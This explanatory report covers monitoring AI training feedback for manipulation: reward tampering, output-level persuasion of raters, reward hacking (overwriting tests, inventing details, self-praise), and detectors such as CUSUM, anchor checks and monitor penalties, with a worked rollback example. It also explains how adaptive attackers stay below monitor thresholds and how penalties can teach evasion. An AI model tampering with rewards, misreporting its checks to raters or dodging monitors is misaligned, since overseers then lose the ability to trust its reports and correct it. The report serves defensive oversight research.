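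Suppose an honest action deserves a 6, and a tampering action deserves a 4 but adds 3 to any score given afterwards. In ordinary training, the tampering action gets a 7, so training favors it. Now suppose the agent decouples the action it asks about from the one it carries out, and carries out each action half the time. The bonus then adds an average of 1.5 to the score of either action. The honest action averages 7.5 and the tampering action 5.5, which preserves the 2-point gap between the scores they deserve.

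Uesato and colleagues prove that under this scheme the average training update is the same as it would be without tampering, even if the supervisor doesn't recognise the tampering. In their tests in a simulated 3D world, standard agents learned to tamper, while decoupled ones avoided it and still did their task well. The guarantee covers only tampering that raises all scores equally, so it applies to a standards shift that makes a rater equally lenient about everything, but not to output-level persuasion, in which the answer under review raises its own score.

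### Judging a monitor by what it misses

People who protect factories and power grids face a similar problem. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) assume an attacker who knows the detector and stays below its alarm limit. Every detector has a detection rate of zero against such an attacker, so they instead compare detectors by the most damage an undetected attack can do and the average time between false alarms. A poster on the same work, *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, plots these two quantities against each other as a curve for each detector. At any given time between false alarms, the detector with the lower curve is better.

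Ordinary tests can make a detector look more reliable than it is, because the attacks in them don't adapt to it. Urbina and colleagues attacked a room-sized water treatment plant by making an acid pump keep running while it reported that it was off. A detector that accumulated evidence over time caught this attack and easily caught several random ones. Its detection rate on those attacks would have been 100%, but that rate doesn't measure how well it would detect an attacker who adapts to it. A detector that judged each reading separately missed the pump attack. Across their experiments, detectors that accumulate evidence left less room for hidden damage at the same rate of false alarms, although most earlier research had used detectors that judge each reading separately.

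The same comparison works for a feedback stream if damage is measured as accumulated influence. The table gives the worst case over all lasting shifts for two detectors applied to normally distributed scores. The first is a Shewhart chart that judges each rating separately, and the second is a CUSUM designed for a shift of 3.3/√γ.

| γ | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 114 | 24 |
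| 10,000 | 960 | 77 |
| 100,000 | 8,400 | 243 |

This adversary eventually sets off an alarm, unlike the attacker in the factory, so the table shows average influence before detection. The gap widens as false alarms become rarer, because hidden influence grows almost in proportion to γ for the Shewhart chart but only with √γ for CUSUM. An overseer choosing between monitors should ask for a curve of hidden influence against γ, calculated from the real noise in the stream, because it is much more informative than a list of simulated manipulations that each monitor caught.

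Urbina and colleagues also found that the damage can depend on how the plant is controlled as well as on the detector. For a feedback stream, this means that accumulated influence is only an indirect measure of the damage, which ultimately depends on how much the trained model changes.

### Whether a few hundredths of a noise unit matter

One could reasonably argue for ignoring shifts this small. One trainer in the interview study marked 0.79 standard deviations lower than a colleague, more than 20 times the worst-case shift for γ = 10,000. Adding up influence also assumes that harm is proportional to the size of the shift. If harm grows with the square of the shift, a shift of 0.5 noise units does almost five times as much harm before detection as one of 0.033, even though CUSUM detects the larger shift within 49 observations. Hidden shifts would then be a minor problem, and the worst case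 would grow only with ln γ.

One reason not to ignore small biases is that training can amplify them. Hahm and colleagues found that 5% of biased pairs was enough. But amplification depends on how the bias is spread across outputs. If every output is scored 0.033 noise units too high, comparisons between outputs stay the same, so there is nothing for training to amplify. If a tenth of the outputs are scored 0.33 too high and the rest are unchanged, the average moves by the same amount, but the higher scores train the system to produce more outputs like that tenth.

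Concentrated influence is therefore more dangerous, but it is also easier to find if the overseer monitors the affected tenth of the stream. At the same false alarm rate, a detector limited to that tenth would catch the shift after about 570 re-ratings of the whole stream instead of 2,330, and the accumulated influence would be 19 noise units instead of 77.

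## Finding what moved and acting on the alarm

An alarm shows that the monitored scores have changed, but not whether the rater or the system changed, when the change began, or which ratings the developer can still use.

### A changed judge or a changed system

When a company monitors a chatbot with a judge model and the average score drops, the chatbot may have got worse, or the judge's developer may have released a stricter version. Li's monitor separates these cases with two sets of e-processes, the running measures of evidence from the betting game. One set tracks live scores, and the other tracks the gap between the judge's scores on anchor items and the human labels.

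To save money, the monitor uses a cheap judge to score every live item and a stronger judge to score a random sample, usually 30%, to correct the cheap judge's errors. It keeps a separate e-process for each combination of topic and scoring criterion, and each tests for a drop below the normal average. At every fifth position in the stream, the strong judge also re-scores a randomly chosen anchor. The anchor e-processes test for movement in either direction.

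The monitor then gives one of three verdicts:

- "None" if neither set raises an alarm.
- "Judge" if the anchors raise an alarm before the live scores do, or within W items afterwards.
- "System" if the live scores raise an alarm and the anchors stay quiet for the next W items.

W is the guard window. It is necessary because a changed judge shifts both sets of scores, and the live scores may trigger an alarm first. When both alarms fall within the window, the verdict is "judge" even if the system changed too, because the live scores are unreliable until the judge is recalibrated.

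Li tested the monitor on two public datasets with human ratings, one of AI assistants' answers and one of summaries. Each run was a stream of 1,200 items with a change at item 300, and Li repeated each condition 60 times. In one condition, the strong judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was more lenient by up to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. The table shows how often the monitor detected this switch.

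| Anchors | Re-scored at | Caught, assistant answers | Caught, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20th position | 4 of 60 (7%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| 150 | Every 8th position | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | Every 5th position | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

With 200 anchors, the median delay on assistant answers was 498 items, or about 100 anchor re-scorings. None of these runs ended in the verdict "system", but this is partly because the live e-processes test only for drops, which a more lenient judge can't cause.

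Li also tried an ordinary z-test on recent anchor gaps, repeated at the 5% level after every new observation, which he describes as the usual industry practice. On assistant answers, it raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams, compared with 3% for the e-processes. In 16 of 60 runs with a change, the z-test went off before the change. A method related to CUSUM, with a threshold calibrated on 60 unchanged streams, had a false alarm rate of 8% but caught the new judge version in only 8% of runs.

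### Anchors that are too slow

A stricter judge is harder to identify because it lowers the live scores as well. Li simulated one by subtracting 0.25 from the strong judge's scores. With 50 anchors re-scored at every twentieth position, the monitor gave the wrong verdict, "system", for 48 of 60 judge changes on assistant answers. It detected a change in every run, but the live scores set off their alarm roughly 300 items before the anchors did. With 200 anchors at every fifth position, all 60 verdicts were right.

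A longer guard window also helps. In another test, Li kept the same judge model but told it to mark more strictly. Of 120 runs, half of which also had a worse system, 29 ended in the verdict "system" with a window of 50 items, 18 with a window of 150, and 10 with a window of 300. Lengthening the window didn't cause more false "judge" verdicts. It only made the overseer wait longer before concluding that the system had changed.

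Li therefore recommends choosing the live monitor first and working out how quickly a changed judge would set it off. The overseer can then do enough anchor re-scoring to catch a changed judge before that happens, and lengthen the window to deal with most of the remaining errors. The full set-up costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything. A cheaper version, at 21%, misses most real drops in the system's quality.

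Pooling the live scores across topics can hide a change completely. In one test, only the answers to creative prompts got worse, in a way the cheap judge couldn't detect. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the milder version of this drop, even when the strong judge scored 30% of the items. A monitor with a separate e-process for each topic detected it in nearly three-quarters of runs. The anchors are also pooled across topics, so a change in a judge would be harder to detect if it affected only creative writing.

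Every judge change in these tests was a new model version, a new prompt or a simulated shift. No system tried to influence the judge, so the results don't measure how well the monitor would perform against manipulation.

The verdicts also need careful reading when manipulation is possible. "Judge" means that the marking has changed, whatever the cause. If an assistant's untested code has gradually lowered the contractors' standards, "judge" is the correct verdict, but it would be a serious mistake for an overseer to think it clears the assistant. Output-level persuasion doesn't change the anchor scores, so it produces the verdict "system", as a real improvement would. The live e-processes would have to test for rises as well as drops to detect either one.

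*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix checks its judge models against human raters. The judges screen short texts explaining why a viewer might like a title. Each week, at least three people label each of about 300 texts, and the majority label counts as correct. The team gets an alert if a judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average human rater on any measure of agreement. The limit loosens when the raters disagree more, so a difficult sample is less likely to cause an alert. With only three raters, though, the standard deviation is a very rough estimate.

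After an alert, Netflix would re-tune the judge's instructions, have a person review them, and keep the old ones as a fallback. The judges stayed within the limit throughout a five-week trial, so this response hasn't been tried on a live system. Kong and colleagues also treat a lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the writing model has got worse. A stricter judge would lower that share too, so the overseer should compare the judge's decisions with people's before relying on this sign.

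### Dating the start of reward hacking

The overseer also needs to know when the change began. The closest evidence comes from studies of reward hacking. A system reward hacks when it earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what its developers wanted.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known weakness in the reward so that they could date the start of hacking. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on scores from a judge model and added 0.5 to the score of any output with a certain feature, such as self-praise or a particular phrase. Because they recorded the bonus separately, they could see when the model began to exploit it. They set the onset at the first training step where both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring outputs with the feature passed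 set limits. They tried 12 pairs of limits, took the most common onset step as the reference, and reported the earliest and latest steps as a range.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. Wang and colleagues then gave several detectors the logs of those six runs, which included the prompts, outputs and total scores but not the bonus. The table compares two of these detectors. The agent is an AI model that can search the logs and run its own calculations. The fixed monitor reads three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately.

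| Task and planted feature | Reference onset (range) | Agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Following instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Following instructions, set format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health advice, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| Health advice, friendly closing | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
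| Health advice, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |

The agent's estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error comes from the set format, which spread so gradually that the reasonable onset dates span more than 140 steps. The fixed monitor missed the hacking in half the runs, and showing it the scores didn't reduce the misses. General-purpose coding agents found the hacking in all six runs, but one of them dated an onset 302 steps too early.

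These results show how well a detector can work out, after training has finished, when hacking occurred. They don't show how soon it would raise an alarm during training, and because all six runs contained hacking, they don't provide a false alarm rate either.

The agent's search method would also work for a person. The agent compares early and late outputs to guess what the shortcut is, measures how common that feature is at a few widely spaced steps, and then looks closely at the steps where it spreads. In an exploratory trial with a different model, the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints (saved versions of the model). It dated one onset to step 631, the final checkpoint, but the reference onset was step 116.

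Wang and colleagues also found that a feature spread sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. In health advice, friendly closings were about equally common in good and bad answers early in training, and hacking began at step 68. Self-praise was much less common in the good answers, and hacking began at step 460. The other task showed the same order. With three runs per task, this is only suggestive, but someone looking for a shortcut could reasonably start with the features that successful answers share.

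*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes a test for hacking. The test changes an output's formatting, checks that the meaning is the same, and measures whether the score changes. A score that depends heavily on formatting suggests that the system is exploiting the evaluator. On 1,200 human-labelled language model outputs, 74% of the test's flags were correct, and it found 79% of the real cases. On other reinforcement learning tasks, such as Atari games, the figures were 78% and 82%.

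In the data from those other tasks, about 21% of the episodes that experts labelled involved hacking. If only 2% had, the same error rates would mean that only about one flag in five was correct. Shihab and colleagues classed 67% of the hacking cases in that data as emerging gradually, 24% as sudden and 9% as intermittent, so an overseer shouldn't expect most changes to have a clear starting point.

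Reward hacking differs from shifting the raters. The judge in the planted-bonus runs was fixed, so those runs are closest to output-level persuasion. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward hacking" more broadly, to include rewriting tests and tampering with rewards, which would count as direct tampering in this report. In a standards shift, the system's outputs might look much the same before and after, so a search of the logs for a spreading feature could find nothing.

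### From the alarm to a restart

The four routes need different tests and different repairs.

| Route | Evidence for it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tampering | The ratings used in training differ from the protected copy | Restore the ratings from the copy |
| Standards shift | Marks on anchor items have moved | Subtract the shift from each rater's marks, or have other raters redo them |
| Output-level persuasion | Anchors are steady, but blind re-ratings or outcome checks show that new outputs got marks they didn't deserve | Discard the ratings, or replace them with ratings from people who have better tools |
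| Selection effect | A feature wins in real pairs but not in matched ones | Add matched pairs, or give less weight to pairs in which only the winner has the feature |

The rest of the procedure is the same whichever route is responsible. Suppose contractors produce 1,000 ratings a day, second raters re-rate 50 of them, and the developer updates the assistant every evening. The detector is the CUSUM described earlier, set to detect a rise from 10% to 15% in over-favourable ratings, with a threshold of 4.74 and an average of 10,000 re-ratings between false alarms. It raises an alarm after 6,000 re-ratings, just after the update on day 120.

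**The developer pauses training on new feedback**, but the contractors keep rating. Nobody should discard anything yet, because the alarm is probably false. If a real shift comes once every 25,000 re-ratings, as the overseer guessed when choosing a threshold, there are about 2.5 false alarms for every real one, so this one has about a 29% chance of being real. A long guard window also does much less harm during the pause, since the assistant isn't learning from suspect ratings while the overseer waits for the anchors.

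With CUSUM, the best estimate of the change point is the moment just after S was last at zero. Here S was last at zero after re-rating 5,660, on day 114. Of the 340 re-ratings since then, 53 (15.6%) were over-favourable, which brings S to 5.09.

This date is rough. Under a standard approximation that assumes plenty of data on both sides of the change, half of such estimates fall within about 65 re-ratings of the true date, but one in ten is off by more than 330, or nearly seven working days. The overseer therefore goes back another seven days and treats all 14,000 ratings from day 107 onwards as suspect. A gradual change would need a wider margin, because detectors tend to date it too late.

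**Second raters re-rate a blind sample from two periods.** The overseer picks 600 outputs from the weeks before day 107 and 600 from days 114 to 120, leaving out any that second raters have already seen. CUSUM tends to go off after an unlucky run, so reusing the re-ratings that set off the alarm would exaggerate the problem. The second raters receive the 1,200 outputs in random order and without dates, so any change in their standards affects both groups equally.

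They find that the original ratings were over-favourable for 61 of the earlier outputs (10.2%) and 93 of the later ones (15.5%). The difference is about 2.8 standard errors. Such a result is roughly 50 times as likely if the rate has risen to 15% as if nothing has changed, which raises the chance of a real shift from 29% to about 95%. If both rates had been close to 10%, the overseer could have released the ratings and resumed training.

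An investigator can test the four routes in turn, starting with direct tampering because comparing two sets of records is quick. Here the ratings used in training match the protected copy. Next, the contractors re-score 200 anchors. The average gap between their scores and the labels has moved by 0.02 noise units, with a standard error of 0.07. A shift in standards large enough to explain the whole rise would have moved it by about 0.25, so leniency can account for at most part of the rise.

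The overseer then looks for what the over-favourable ratings have in common. Of the 600 later outputs, 240 end with a list of checks that the assistant says it carried out. The original rating was over-favourable for 57 of these (24%), but for only 36 of the other 360 (10%). To test the effect of the list, the overseer removes it from 200 programs and gives the two versions to different contractors. The versions with the list score half a mark higher on average, although the code is identical. This points to output-level persuasion, because if a selection effect were the whole explanation, removing the list would have made little difference to the ratings.

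**One response is to discard or reweight the affected ratings.** A search finds the list in 3,500 of the 14,000 suspect outputs. Replacing only those ratings at $2 each costs $7,000, instead of $28,000 for all of them. The new raters see the programs without the list and with full test results. Subtracting half a mark from the old ratings would be cheaper, but it would lower the ratings of working and broken programs equally, although the list probably raises the ratings of broken ones more. Subtraction suits a standards shift better, because such a shift affects all outputs in much the same way.

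Replacing the ratings doesn't undo the 14 updates already made with them, so the developer goes back to the checkpoint saved on the evening of day 106 and trains it on the corrected ratings. A reward model fitted to the old ratings also needs refitting, or it will keep rewarding the list.

*EvalStop* (2026) automates part of this step. It ends a training run after a set number of consecutive falls in an evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. In a simulation, 98% of the runs it stopped involved reward hacking, and it stopped 99% of the runs that did. The method only works if the evaluation score falls when hacking begins, but in the example the contractors' ratings rose.

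The older checkpoint may already write the list occasionally. If contractors still reward it, training could make it common again, so before resuming training, the developer should give the contractors test results or hide the list from them.

To restart the detector, the overseer resets S to zero but keeps the normal rate at 10%, because a new estimate from recent weeks would include the inflated ratings. For the first few months, the overseer could lower the threshold to 3.46. If the rate rose to 15% again, the detector would then catch it after an average of about 203 re-ratings instead of 307, but false alarms would come every 50 working days instead of every 200. The overseer should also record every alarm, including the unexplained ones, because alarms that come too often can be a sign of a hidden shift.

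### Whether the alarm should enter the reward

A developer could respond automatically by lowering the reward whenever a monitor flags something. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B in three settings. In the coding setting, the model could overwrite the tests for its own programs. In medical chat, it could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. When writing biographies, it could raise its score by inventing details. The monitors were either judge models or probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Each experiment had ten runs.

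Simple penalties worked poorly in the coding setting. Most runs still hacked the reward, and the trained models solved far fewer problems than models trained without the loophole. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Several judges did about equally well on a test set, but models trained with one solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for another. Even without a monitor, making the problems easier cut the share of runs taken over by hacking from 100% to 60%.

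Wong and colleagues then improved the design for the other two settings. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. With probes, they dropped flagged outputs from training instead of penalising them. Compared with no monitoring, the improved judge cut hacking in medical chat by 23.2 percentage points with no loss of performance, and the improved probe cut it by 22.4 points with a loss of 1.2. In biographies, the judge cut hacking by 86.2 points, but the probe cut it by only 9. They conclude that no method in any of their experiments completely removed hacking without affecting performance.

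Penalising what a monitor flags can also teach a system to avoid being flagged. This is a particular concern because the overseer depends on the same monitor to find out whether anything is wrong.

An alarm on a feedback stream is even less suitable as the basis for a penalty than a flag on a single output. In the worked example, the alarm covered 340 re-ratings, and 287 of those showed no problem, so lowering the reward for the whole period would mostly penalise honest work. The alarm is more useful as a reason to pause training, investigate, and have a person decide which ratings to remove. Removing ratings still affects what the system learns, though less directly than a penalty does.

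The same problem would arise if a developer used a monitoring judge as a reward model, as Kong and colleagues suggest doing with theirs in the future. The overseer would then need another check that is not used in training, such as the weekly human labels.

The overseer could set aside ten of the 50 daily blind re-ratings for a separate record that never influences training or any decision about which ratings to keep. The main detector would then take about eight working days instead of six to catch the rise to 15%. But if alarms became rare after a repair, the separate record could help show whether over-favourable ratings had become rare too.
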